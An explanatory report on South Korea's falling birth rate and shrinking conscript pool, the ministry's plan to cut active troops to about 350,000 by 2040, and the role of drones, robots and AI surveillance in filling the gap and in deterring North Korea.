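# South Korea's plans to replace missing soldiers and workers with AI and robots

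## How short of soldiers will South Korea be?

South Korea has about 52 million people, one of the world's lowest birth rates and a conscript army. The Korean War stopped in 1953 with an armistice, not a peace treaty, and South Korean soldiers still face the North across the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometres wide that runs across the peninsula. The supply of young men is shrinking quickly. The government of President Lee Jae Myung, in office since June 2025, is preparing a plan under which the armed forces would shrink from about 450,000 full-time troops in 2025 to about 350,000 in 2040, with drones, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) covering part of the gap. Industry is also trying to use machines to make up for missing workers. How much the machines would have to do depends on how many people will be missing. The shortage of soldiers is unusually easy to work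 out, because every man who will be 20 in 2040 is already alive.

### How conscription works

South Korea's constitution obliges every citizen to defend the country, but the Military Service Act drafts only men, according to Yang Uk (양, 2025) of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies. Every able-bodied man between 18 and 38 must serve. Most have a medical examination at about 19 and serve 18 months in the Army or Marine Corps, 20 in the Navy or 21 in the Air Force (Yi, 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). A man can instead apply to become a noncommissioned officer (NCO), the rank between enlisted men and commissioned officers, with an initial commitment of four years, or a commissioned officer, with one of three years. Few do, because the conscript route is shorter and has no selection process. Women can join only as volunteers, and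 only as officers or NCOs.

Governments have changed the length of conscripts' service many times. It was 24 months in 1949, reached 48 during the Korean War, went back up to 36 after North Korean commandos attacked the presidential palace in 1968, and has mostly fallen since. 양 complains that at every election politicians try to win over young men and their families by promising shorter service or an all-volunteer force.

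About 80% of men who take the examination go on to active duty, according to The Korea Times' *'Fundamental' overhaul of military service system vital for nat'l security* (2026). Another 10% or so, mostly men with lower fitness grades, do "supplementary" service in public institutions or designated industries.

### Why more babies now will not help

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates held. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. South Korea's rate was 0.78 in 2022, according to *데이터로 보는 병역자원*, a National Assembly Library brief by 손 and 황 (2023), and Yi gives 0.93 for April 2026. This rise will not give the army more soldiers for two decades, because a boy born in April 2026 turns 20 in 2046.

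The conscript pool is the number of men who turn 20 in a given year, including those who get medical exemptions, do alternative service or become officers. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) reports the defence ministry's figures for it. The 2025 figure below is the interior ministry's, as reported by The Korea Times. The newspaper describes it as the number of men "in their 20s", but it is so small that it must cover only men aged 20.

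| Year | Year of birth | Conscript pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1999 | 332,000 |
| 2022 | 2002 | 257,000 |
| 2025 | 2005 | 224,000 |
| 2035 | 2015 | 228,000 (projected) |
| 2043 | 2023 | 120,000 (projected) |

The first drop in the draft pool is over. The pool will hardly change for about a decade, then nearly halve in eight years. Hong So-young, head of the Military Manpower Administration, which runs the draft, told parliament in October 2026 that the pool would plunge after 2037 and fall below 150,000 after 2040.

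The figure in the last row is unlikely to be far off, because the boys who will turn 20 in 2043 were born in 2023. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back has cited about 118,000 newborns for that year, in The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. He must have meant boys, since total births were about twice as many.

### From 639,000 troops to 450,000

Active strength, meaning full-time soldiers, sailors, airmen and marines but not reservists or civilians, was 639,000 in 2012 by 손 and 황's count. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) gives 618,000 for 2017 and 555,000 for 2020, with a target of 500,000 for the end of 2022. The whole reduction was deliberate. A reform programme that began in 2006 aimed at a smaller, better-equipped force, and the ministry dissolved units to meet that aim.

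The government did not plan for the armed forces to fall below 500,000. Militarnyi's *South Korea's Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*, citing a government report, puts active strength at 563,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025. At the end of 2023 the armed forces had 477,000 people, a shortfall against the 500,000 target that 양 equates with about six Army brigades. That same year the government repealed the law that had required 500,000 full-time troops. Over the whole restructuring, the armed forces disbanded or merged 17 divisions and other large units.

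South Korea's military has shrunk faster than forecasters expected. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analysis (KIDA) projected that troop strength would not fall to about 450,000 until 2033, but it had fallen to that level by July 2025. As late as May 2025, 양 expected it to stay at about 470,000 for another five or six years.

Births cannot explain KIDA's forecasting error, since the men who turned 20 in 2025 were already 18 when it published. Recruitment and fitness are more likely causes. Herald Business' *Defense Security Command overhaul, service academy merger under review* mentions a declining application rate among junior officers, and Yang Nakgyu, in *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year*, pointed to a falling share of men who qualify for active duty. KIDA also expects the force to drop below 400,000 in 2038 under the current system. Given its earlier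 error, the drop could easily come sooner.

Reports give different figures for South Korea's current troop strength, but the planned cuts would leave about 350,000 in either case. 김 (2026), in *“이등병 사라진다”…근본부터 확 바뀌는 한국 군대*, describes a cut of 130,000 from about 480,000. NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) reports that the ministry's briefing to the president on 5 August gave a cut of about 100,000 from about 450,000. The higher starting figure is probably authorised strength, meaning posts on paper, and the lower one the number of people who fill them. 김 does write of reducing authorised posts, but the ministry has not confirmed this explanation. One of its officials said it would release the exact cuts only once the president had approved the plan.

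### The draft plan for 2040

Ahn's August briefing set the total for all defence personnel at about 500,000 in 2040, against 560,000 now. This total includes civilians and the standing reserve, who are part-time reservists that serve more days a year than ordinary reservists and fill posts in active units. *현역병 ‘4→3계급’ 축소... 국방부, 64년 만의 군 인력 구조 대수술* (임, 2026) reported from a ministry seminar in June that the ministry wants 50,000 of these part-timers by 2040. With 350,000 active troops, that leaves about 100,000 civilians. Each part-timer counts as one person in the total, so 500,000 overstates how many people would be at work on an ordinary day.

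Career soldiers (officers and NCOs) would rise from 40% to 63% of the active force, while conscripts would fall from 60% to 37%. The ministry would make the cuts in three steps, ending in 2030, 2035 and 2040, because, its official said, the steep reductions of earlier reforms had caused difficulties.

All of this is still a proposal. The ministry first promised the plan for June 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Defense Reform Task Force Holds First Meeting*, but the date had moved to July by the June seminar and to autumn by August. When 김 wrote on 5 October, the plan still needed approval from the defence reform committee and the president's signature, and it appears not to have been approved by early December. The 500,000 total and the 37–63 split come from the ministry itself, while the 350,000 comes from press reports and agrees with the ministry's briefing.

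The cut is also smaller than it looks, because the defense ministry projected in 2022 that the existing draft would yield 350,000 to 365,000 troops in 2040 anyway. The planned size of the force mostly follows from that forecast. The government's real choice is the mix of conscripts and career soldiers, which is harder to achieve.

### What a pool of 120,000 can supply

The number of conscripts in uniform at any moment follows from a short formula:

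conscripts serving = conscript pool × share who serve × term in years

It works for the present. A pool of 224,000, an 80% share and a term of 1.5 years give about 269,000 conscripts, and 60% of 450,000 troops is 270,000. For 2043 the plan's requirement is 37% of 350,000, or about 130,000 conscripts. The pool of 120,000 would supply these numbers:

| Share who serve | 18-month term | 10-month term |
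|---|---|---|
| 100% (upper limit) | 180,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% (active plus today's supplementary share) | 162,000 | 90,000 |
| 80% (today's active share) | 144,000 | 80,000 |

If the same share of men serves as today, the plan would have 14,000 more men than it needs with 18 months of service, but it would fall short with 10 months even if every man served. The pool of men would be slightly larger in 2040, the target year, than in 2043. The ministry's 2022 projection put the 2040 pool at 135,000, which would still yield at most 112,500 soldiers at a time with 10 months of service.

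The spare 14,000 could also disappear, because the ministry wants about 50,000 technical NCOs to run advanced weapons. If each serves four or five years, it needs 10,000 to 12,500 new ones a year. If these recruits would otherwise have served a year and a half as conscripts, the conscript total would fall by 15,000 to 19,000, to just under 130,000. The loss would be smaller if some NCOs stayed longer or were women.

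This makes the reform of supplementary service important. The Star's *South Korea to phase out supplementary military service* (2026) reports that the government is considering shrinking and eventually abolishing the service. Raising the share from 80% to 90% would add 18,000 conscripts in 2043, about as many as the technical NCOs would take away. But many of the extra men would have lower fitness grades. One option under review would let them apply for a form of active duty in which soldiers commute from home.

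Career soldiers are the larger problem. If they made up 63% of a 350,000-strong force in 2040, the ministry would need about 220,000 of them, compared with 180,000 today (40% of 450,000). Even when it was aiming for 500,000 troops, it planned for only about 200,000 officers and NCOs. It would have to find the extra 40,000 from a generation about half the size. If the average career soldier stayed ten years, a figure used here only for illustration, today's force would need 18,000 recruits a year, equal to 8% of the 2025 conscript pool. The 2040 force would need 22,000, equal to 18% of the pool in 2043. Recruiting more women, who already serve as career soldiers, would lower the burden on men, but the ministry would still need a larger share of each age group than it does today.

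### Selective enlistment

To address the shortage, Lee has promoted selective enlistment since his election campaign. Conscription would stay, but a man could choose between a short term as an ordinary soldier and a longer, better-paid one as a technical NCO. In the version Yi described in June 2026, the terms were 10 and 36 months.

The ministry has been reluctant to shorten conscript service, and the table above gives it good reason to be. By August the proposed service lengths had changed. *Lee pushes for 'selective enlistment' to build smart, strong armed forces* (Yi, 2026) gave the choice as 18 to 21 months as a conscript, which is the current term, or four to five years as an NCO. Lee's Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October, printed in full in NewsTomato's *이 대통령 "선택적 모병제 통해 간부 중심 전환"(전문)* (2026), offered the same choice without specifying lengths, and Park was still reporting 10 and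 36 months on 20 October. *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행”* (이, 2026) reports that the president's office intends to settle the details by the end of 2026 and start in 2027.

Too few men may choose the long option. Yang Uk told Yi that, given the demographics, troop levels would still be hard to maintain with a shift towards recruitment. Lee Il-woo, secretary-general of the Korea Defense Network, said that applications for short-term NCO posts are already low because many young people would rather start work sooner than take a junior NCO's pay and give up their freedom. A 10-month term would make this worse by making conscription more attractive. The August version does not solve the problem, because an NCO would serve at least 27 months longer than a conscript, compared with 26 months longer under the June terms.

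Medical students already face a similar choice between serving 36 months as military doctors and 18 as ordinary conscripts. *유영하 "여성 징병제 도입 논의 시작해야"* (조, 2026) cites ministry data showing that the number who enlisted as conscripts rose from 150 in 2020 to 2,838 by August 2025. Doctors have unusual career prospects, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a bad sign for any scheme that needs young men to volunteer for extra years.

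The government is trying to attract career soldiers with better pay and help moving into civilian work afterwards. It has raised base pay by 6.6%, introduced a savings plan for long service and increased duty allowances, Herald Business reports. Lee promised a further large rise in junior officers' base pay, and bigger incentives for short-service NCOs, from 2027. The ministry aims to pay a newly appointed staff sergeant about 40 million won a year (roughly $27,000) by 2029, and Ahn has spoken of 60 to 70 million for senior NCOs. The ministry is also designing a path from technical NCO service into civilian jobs, and it plans large housing complexes for military families in regional cities. It would add a fifth NCO rank, because sergeants can now wait up to 17 years for promotion from the second-highest one. The pay rises could well bring in more applicants, but it is much less certain that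 they will increase the number of career soldiers by 40,000 when civilian employers are also short of young workers.

### Conscripting women

The main alternative is to draft women, which would roughly double the 2043 draft pool, to about the size of today's male pool. At a parliamentary audit of the manpower agency on 12 October 2026, Yoo Yeong-ha of the main opposition People Power Party called for an official debate on the idea, citing Denmark's extension of its draft to women. He argued that three to five years would be enough to prepare. He also said the ministry should first show that it can find enough technical NCOs willing to serve four or five years. Chun Ha-ram of the smaller Reform Party compared the present policy to "wringing a dry towel".

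The public may be more open than the government to conscripting women. In a poll of 1,006 adults on 18 August, six in ten supported mandatory enlistment for women, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The Reform Institute, a party-affiliated think tank, ran the poll, so the result warrants some caution. Documented sexual abuse in the armed forces and a bitter divide between young men and women over gender politics have long led most politicians to avoid the subject. Hong told the lawmakers that neither the agency nor the ministry is officially considering universal conscription. For now, they are trying to increase the number of female officers.

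## What are AI and robots meant to do in the armed forces?

The Army began forming drone and robot units before its shortage of soldiers became acute. In 2018, when the armed forces still had close to 600,000 troops, it formed its first Dronebot combat unit to test small drones and ground robots in reconnaissance and attack. The more ambitious Army TIGER programme would put infantry in armoured vehicles, connect them by network and equip them with drones, robots and AI. The Army named a pilot brigade in 2022 and planned to convert all its combat brigades by 2040.

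The Ministry of National Defense extended the idea to the other services in 2023 with Defense Innovation 4.0, a policy of the previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol. The official outline, *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, presents a smaller force built around manned and uncrewed systems as the solution to the manpower shortage, but gives no figure for how many fewer soldiers would be needed. The policy set out three stages for machines: remote control, then semi-autonomy, then autonomy. Most of what the Army showed in 2026 still seems to be at the remote-control stage, with AI advising commanders.

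The military has since added newer goals. The Army now calls its programme Army TIGER+ and wants to become a manned-unmanned force by 2040. In September 2026 the ministry began pushing for a defence AI law and for "sovereign AI", which South Korea would develop and control itself, according to 오 (2026), in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*. The Army told parliament in October that it would turn every unit into an AI-based "smart unit" by 2034. A single terminal would handle personnel paperwork, logistics, drone control and targeting, according to 오 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 'AI 스마트부대' 전환*. The ministry has also opened the first of five planned AI research hubs, in Pangyo, south of Seoul. Engineers there will train humanoid and legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and check for dangerous chemicals, according to Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center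 to power next-generation combat systems*.

### Guarding the border fence

The ministry's clearest target is for the general outposts (GOPs), the guard positions along the fence south of the DMZ, where about 22,000 soldiers serve. Ahn set a goal of about 6,000 by around 2040, subject to operational reviews at each stage, according to 송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다①]병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*. The border is about 250 kilometres long, so the number of soldiers per kilometre would fall from 88 to 24, including those asleep or off duty. Ahn said in April that keeping troops lined up along the wire was "physically impossible", Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. Kang Shin-chul had replaced him as minister by October, but the Army was still working towards an AI-based border guard.

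Soldiers now watch the fence continuously. In the new system, sensors on the fence and drones above it would watch instead and send their data over a common network. AI software would pick out anything unusual, identify possible threats, track their movement and predict when they will arrive (Hwang, 2026, *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support*). A mobile unit would then go to the spot. The network would also include multi-legged combat robots, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis reproduced in UNDEF's *Corea del Sur impulsa la integración de sistemas de uso militar*.

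The Army drew up a plan in 2026 to reorganise the guards in two steps. Front-line divisions would first form dedicated GOP guard units. Each corps, a formation of several divisions, would later form a GOP guard brigade to run its whole sector, according to *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* (박, 2026).

South Korea has relied on electronic fences before, with mixed results. In the mid-2010s the Army fitted the front-line fence with detection cables and cameras that feed control rooms. People have crossed it undetected since, and three of the best-known cases happened in one division's sector on the east coast:

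- In November 2020 a North Korean man climbed the fence without setting off an alarm, because a part of the sensor had come loose. Soldiers found him about 14 hours later.
- In February 2021 another man swam south around the border and got in through a drain. Cameras recorded him ten times and alarms sounded twice, but the soldier on duty dismissed them as false.
- On 1 January 2022 the man from the 2020 case climbed back into the North. Cameras recorded him five times and an alarm sounded. The soldiers who went to check reported nothing wrong.

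The equipment failed only in 2020. In the other two cases it worked, but people misread its signals, probably because wind and animals set off so many false alarms. Software that can tell a person from a deer would help with this problem, so the ministry's idea is sensible. But a mistake would matter more than it does now, because fewer soldiers would be nearby to correct it. The ministry does not appear to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the new system, so outsiders cannot judge whether 6,000 guards would be enough.

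If the plan works completely, it will save 16,000 posts, which is about an eighth of the planned cut of 130,000, or a sixth if the cut is really 100,000. The saving will be smaller if the Army moves many of the guards into the mobile units instead of abolishing their posts.

### Soldiers and machines in one unit

Manned-unmanned teaming means soldiers and uncrewed systems fighting as one unit, usually with the machines in front. The Army is testing it with two new formations. In January 2026 it launched an integrated uncrewed combat unit, whose six elements cover drones and counter-drone operations, robots, cyber and electromagnetic activities, networks, and support, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). In July it set up an experimental squad. The squad's trials in Gangwon Province combine soldiers with drones, legged robots and autonomous vehicles, according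 to the OECD's *South Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads*. The Army wants to repeat the trials with a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028.

The Army demonstrated its plans publicly on 14 October at a training ground in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. The exercise had three phases: drone and counter-drone warfare, an advance led by uncrewed systems, and a combined attack by machines and crewed forces. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes how 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types searched for the simulated enemy and sent live video to a command post. An AI system recommended which weapons to use, and the battalion commander made the decision. A 120-millimetre mortar then fired, followed by three drones carrying grenades.

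Other drones laid smoke while uncrewed vehicles checked a minefield. Engineers then cleared a lane, and an uncrewed team went through it ahead of the tanks and armoured vehicles. Soldiers still had to get out and fight through the last position on foot. Drones and ground vehicles brought them ammunition and first-aid kits. The Army also shot down a drone with a laser weapon called Cheongwang.

The exercise was a demonstration rather than a test against an opponent. The Army chose the ground, the targets and the order of events, and some of the 85 systems on show were prototypes. The exercise showed that the Army can connect many machines and have them do their jobs in sequence. It did not show how many would survive enemy fire, or whether a squad with robots needs fewer people to do the same job. The Army has apparently published no measured results from the squad trials, such as losses,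 hit rates or the number of operators. It could get them fairly easily by sending an ordinary squad and one with robots on the same mission at its combat training centre in Inje, where units fight mock battles against a resident opposing force.

*韩国无人机作战体系加速成形* (Liu Bei, 2026), an article on the Chinese military's news site, describes a formation flight by a crewed FA-50 light fighter and a 150-kilogram jet drone from Korea Aerospace Industries. They flew together for about 20 minutes, 9 to 30 metres apart. In the next flight, due in December 2026, the fighter's pilot is to control the drone directly. The eventual aim is to pair a stealthier drone with the two-seat version of the KF-21 fighter. Liu also reports that in August a South Korean attack drone twice took off from the amphibious ship *Marado* and fell into the sea. Chinese military media have reasons to dwell on such failures, so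 the report calls for some caution, but it is more specific than most of what the South Korean forces have released about their trials.

### Drones in quantity

The ministry announced its "500,000 drone warriors" scheme in September 2025. It wants every member of the armed forces to be able to fly a drone as routinely as they use a rifle, as an official told Bahk (2026), in *Korea overhauls UAV command structure, plans drone training for all soldiers*. The scheme does not involve 500,000 drones or specialist pilots. The ministry made the 36th Infantry Division its first test unit for small drones and counter-drone work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Training 500,000 Drone Warriors... First Drone Demonstration Unit Designated*.

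The armed forces had only about 1,100 training drones at that point. According to Militarnyi's *South Korea to Train 500,000 Drone Operators*, the ministry planned to buy 11,000 more in 2026 for 20.5 billion won. That is about $1,300 each, roughly the price of a good consumer drone. 송 puts the exact number at 11,265 and the scheme's 2026 budget at 33 billion won, which presumably covers more than the aircraft.

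In June 2026 Ahn said the military would produce 110,000 drones by 2029, and early news stories such as AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) carried that number. The ministry then revised it to about 60,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea* (2026). Bahk reported the same day that these are training drones, about one per squad. That is consistent with a force of 450,000 troops, which would have one drone for every seven or eight people.

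In November Liu still gave a total of 110,000, including the 60,000 for training. Ahn may have meant something like this, but it would require about 50,000 other drones by 2029, and the only comparable purchase the ministry has announced is of about 20,000 by 2030. The safest reading is a target of 60,000 training drones, not an order for them. If the ministry buys another 17,000 in 2027, as Liu reports, it will have bought about 28,000 in two years and will need about as many again in the next two to reach the target.

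The drones meant for combat will come later. The ministry plans to start fielding short-range reconnaissance drones and small attack drones in earnest from 2028 and to have more than 20,000 cheap, expendable ones by 2030. It also wants K-LUCAS, a long-range attack drone, in service before 2030, and is developing drone swarms coordinated by AI. By 2040 it aims to have about thirty times as many drones as today, including uncrewed boats and submarines, and aircraft that accompany fighter jets. The ministry has published neither its current number of drones nor its target number, so outsiders can't check its progress or tell how large the force would be.

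Lee's government has also dismantled the Drone Operations Command, which Yoon's government created in 2023 with its own units and strike drones. It did so after prosecutors accused Yoon of using a drone incursion into North Korea to justify his attempt at martial law in 2024. *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (Bahk, 2026) reports that a Defense Drone Agency replaced the command on 1 November 2026, with 100 staff instead of about 280 and no combat units. The armed services take over the drones and will use them for both reconnaissance and strikes. The agency is supposed to help them buy drones faster by certifying commercial models in advance, but the ministry is still seeking legislation to speed up purchases.

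Spending on drones and AI is small but rising. According to Liu, the 2027 budget includes about 800 billion won for drones and counter-drone weapons, up from 670 billion, and 773 billion for AI and manned-unmanned teaming, up from 497 billion. Together, these make up about 2% of the 73.3 trillion won defence budget.

### Supply, repair and transport

Support work might be a better place than combat to replace soldiers with robots, since much of it is repetitive and happens away from the enemy. The Army has only begun to look into this. Hwang reports that in April 2026 its Logistics Command was choosing an institute to study where AI-equipped robots could help with maintenance, supply, transport, ammunition handling, medical services and military policing. The study is also meant to determine what performance the Army needs from the robots and when it could adopt them.

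Hanwha's multipurpose ground vehicle is closer to service. The Army plans to deploy it in 2027 and 2028 to carry ammunition, supplies and wounded soldiers and to do some reconnaissance. The research firm GlobalData sees the decision to deploy ground vehicles on a large scale mainly as a response to falling recruitment (Singsit, 2026, *South Korea UGV push more manpower move than tech gap fix*). That may well be the motive, but it does not show how many porters, drivers or stretcher-bearers a vehicle replaces.

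The ministry has also talked to Hyundai Motor about robots for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics. *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall* (Shin, 2026) lists the candidates as of May: the four-legged robot Spot, a small wheeled platform called MobED, and the X-ble Shoulder, a wearable frame that supports a worker's arms. The two sides were then exploring a partnership and had not announced a contract. The X-ble Shoulder could make a soldier's work easier, but it could not do the work without someone wearing it.

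### How many soldiers would the machines replace?

For most of the systems, no official source appears to have given a number.

| System | Status in early December 2026 | Stated saving in soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance of the GOP fence | Planned, with reviews at each stage | 16,000 by 2040 |
| Manned-unmanned squad | In trials since July 2026 | None known |
| Training drones | In service; 11,265 planned for 2026 | None known |
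| Cheap reconnaissance and attack drones | Planned, more than 20,000 by 2030 | None known |
| K-LUCAS attack drone | Planned for before 2030 | None known |
| Hanwha ground vehicle | Planned for 2027–28 | None known |
| Hyundai Motor robots | Talks in May 2026 | None known |
| Four-legged counter-terrorism robots | Test deployment in August 2024 | None known |
| Humanoid helmsman for the Navy | First test in July 2026 | None known |
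| Hyundai Rotem teaming tank | In development for the 2030s | None known |
| Automated K9 howitzer | In development | Two per gun (manufacturer) |

The K9 howitzer is an exception because the number of soldiers it would save can be checked. Hanwha is gradually automating the K9, according to Kim's (2026) *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*. An automatic turret for the next version would reduce the crew from five to three. The Army has more than 1,000 K9s, so converting them all would save over 2,000 soldiers, a modest number.

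Drones are harder to count this way because they need people too. 송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다④] 드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, points out that somebody still has to fly them, interpret what they see, repair them and step in when the link fails, so having thirty times as many drones will not reduce troop numbers in proportion. Major General Lee Kyung-jin, head of the Army's policy office, told reporters at the October exercise that he wants one person to run several machines instead of one. With one operator per machine, robots keep soldiers out of danger but do not reduce the number of soldiers the Army needs.

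## Would a smaller, automated force still deter North Korea?

Deterrence means convincing an opponent that an attack would not be worth it. A state can do this by threatening punishment or by making the attack likely to fail. Strategists call the second approach deterrence by denial. South Korea needs to deter an invasion, artillery and missile attacks, the use of nuclear weapons, and border clashes. Troop numbers matter a lot for stopping an invasion but hardly at all for stopping a nuclear strike, so how much a cut to 350,000 troops would weaken the South depends on the threat.

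### North Korea's soldiers and drones

Estimates of the North's active strength differ by more than 200,000 troops. The South's 2022 defence white paper gave 1.28 million, including 1.1 million in the army. *Net Assessment-Based Study to Determine the Optimal Size* (Kim and Choi, 2023) reports that some people doubted this total because the ministry had used it for eight years. In 2018 Tak Sung-han, a researcher at KIDA, estimated about 1.05 million regular troops for the period to 2040, based on the number of 16-year-old boys in the North and assuming that 70% of them enlist. The Korea Times (2024) reported about 1.14 million.

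Some of these soldiers now have recent combat experience. The North sent about 12,000 to fight for Russia in the Kursk region, and Yang Uk (양) says they played a large part in Russia's victory there. More than 8,000 were in Russia in September 2026, when Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, warned that another 10,000 were on their way (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea preparing 10,000 troop deployment to Russia, Zelensky warns*). Sokolin reported in November that a former Ukrainian official thought a deployment that large was unlikely this winter (2026, *North Korean troop dispatch to Russia unlikely in winter*). Ukrainian military intelligence says that some veterans have gone home to work as instructors.

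North Korea's drone programme has moved quickly. According to *South Korea's 500,000 Drone Warriors Will Be a Hollow Force* (Jung, 2026), the North showed prototypes of an attack drone in August 2024 and truck-mounted launchers in October 2025. *South Korea's Drone Security* (Yang, 2026) describes newer models, including attack drones with a range of about 100 kilometres, others that reportedly fly more than 1,000 kilometres, and cardboard drones meant for mass production. More than 10,000 North Korean workers are reportedly helping to build drones in Russia, and Zelensky says Moscow has helped the North set up production at home.

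In an exercise in March 2026, North Korean attack drones struck first, anti-tank missiles followed, and tanks advanced last. Yang sees this as a departure from Soviet practice, in which artillery strikes before the tanks advance. The exercise was staged, and much of the other evidence of the threat comes from Ukrainian officials, who want allies to take it seriously. The South's defence minister, Kang, told parliament in November that the South still had the upper hand in conventional forces but that the North was closing the gap in technology (Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*).

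### Which threats depend on headcount?

Soldiers matter most in an invasion. Kim and Choi expect the North to attack by surprise and seek a quick victory before American reinforcements arrive, while conducting irregular operations in the South's rear. Reservists need time to mobilise, so the full-time force would have to hold on its own at first.

The South needs radars, interceptors, shelters and the means to destroy launchers to defend against bombardment, because extra infantry cannot stop shells or missiles. Yang expects the North to first send waves of cheap long-range drones and rockets to use up the South's Patriot and Cheongung-II interceptors, then fire its scarcer ballistic missiles at air bases and command posts. An interceptor can cost several million dollars, while a long-range attack drone can cost tens of thousands. Cheaper defences such as the Cheongwang laser would therefore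 help, whatever the size of the army.

The number of soldiers matters least against nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ahn gave parliament an estimate of 80 to 120 North Korean weapons in August 2026, just after US President Donald Trump had given a figure of 57. South Korea has none, and Ahn said it had no plan to build any.

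A large army has not prevented border incidents. In 2010, when the South had well over 600,000 troops, the North sank the corvette *Cheonan* and shelled Yeonpyeong Island. In December 2022 five North Korean drones entered the South's airspace, and one reached the no-fly zone around the president's office. More guards would have made little difference to any of these incidents, though they might catch more people climbing the fence.

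### How many soldiers would be enough?

Several researchers have estimated the force the South needs against an invasion. Kim and Choi use a ratio from an Army planning manual, under which a force in prepared positions should be able to resist an attacker with three times its combat power, or two and a half times if its positions are improvised. They divide the number of the North's troops by this ratio to get the minimum for the South. The middle row applies their method to the third estimate of the North's strength.

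| North Korean troops | South Korean troops needed at 3 to 1 | Needed at 2.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 427,000 | 512,000 |
| 1.14 million | 380,000 | 456,000 |
| 1.05 million | 350,000 | 420,000 |

South Korea's current force of 450,000 meets the 3-to-1 standard on every estimate. The 350,000 planned for 2040 would only just meet it on the lowest estimate and would fall short on the others.

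Kim and Choi conclude that South Korea needs about 500,000 troops if the North has 1.28 million, and about 380,000 if it has 1.05 million. *South Korea needs 500,000 active troops to counter potential NK attacks* (2025) reported that Kim Jeong-hyuck, by then at an Army research centre, and Jee Hyo-keun used the ratio with the higher estimate and called for at least 500,000. The figure that reached the newspapers therefore depends heavily on a count of North Korean soldiers that Kim's earlier study had treated as possibly too high.

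The three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. In the historical battles behind it, defenders beat an attacker three times as strong about half the time. It also describes combat power at a particular place, whereas a count of everyone in uniform includes sailors and clerks and ignores differences in weapons. For a whole theatre of war, Kim and Choi cite the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who thinks an attacker has a chance with a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. They infer that the South needs at least 600,000 troops, but dividing the North's 1.28 million by 1.5 gives about 850,000. The South already falls far short of that, yet the North has not invaded, so something other than troop numbers must account for much of the deterrence.

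Other researchers have compared South Korea with countries of similar population, defence spending or exposure to conflict. The three estimates that Kim and Choi average are 327,000, 376,000 and 462,000 soldiers. The planned force falls within this range, but the method is based on how many soldiers comparable countries have, and South Korea may need a different number against North Korea. None of these estimates includes drones or robots, and no public study seems to estimate how many soldiers a given number of machines would replace.

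Going into the North would take many more people than defending against it. *The Collapse of North Korea* (Bennett and Lind, 2011) estimated that stabilising the country after its government fell would take 260,000 to 400,000 troops, assuming a fairly peaceful collapse. They would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, control borders and disarm the army. Drones could watch the roads, but they could not search a bunker or disarm a garrison. The South does not need to be able to occupy the North to deter an invasion. But if the North collapsed, the South might have to stabilise it anyway, and would then have to rely on reservists and allies.

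### The case for machines

The government's first argument is that it has no choice, because there will be too few recruits. Ahn also argued in April that cheap drones can now neutralise expensive weapons, according to The Korea Times. Jang Won-joon, who teaches defence technology at Jeonbuk National University, told Stars and Stripes that a more technologically advanced military would be better able to conduct surveillance, make decisions and carry out precision strikes without American help. He said this would strengthen the alliance as long as the two forces stay coordinated.

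Brigadier General Kurt Helphinstine, deputy commander of the US 7th Air Force in South Korea, said that large numbers of cheap drones can overwhelm an enemy's defences, while AI improves surveillance and targeting and reduces the risk to pilots. He argued that this directly strengthens deterrence by denial.

The reasoning is sound for an invasion. The North would have to gather vehicles and ammunition near the border and move them south along a few valleys. If drones find them early and guns, missiles and other drones hit them within minutes, the attack could fail before it reaches most of the defenders. Machines in the most exposed positions would also save lives, which matters more to an army that can't easily replace its losses. But Ahn, Jang and Helphinstine gave no figures for how much of this the South could do with 100,000 fewer troops, and an air force needs far fewer people than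 an army to hold its part of the front.

Drones would also help the attacker. Yang expects the North to open any war by launching thousands of small drones at guard posts, anti-tank positions, radars and headquarters, and then at anything that moves near the front. The new border system's mobile units should cope with a man climbing the fence in peacetime, but in a war drones could destroy them on the road.

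### People, signals and parts

Large drones need the most people on the ground. The American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, needs a pilot, a sensor operator, a ground control station, a satellite link and a maintenance crew, according to Song (송). The US Marine Corps set up a battalion in June 2026 just to maintain large drones. South Korea's military would have to compete for such people with the country's industry, which was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, including 6,561 in software.

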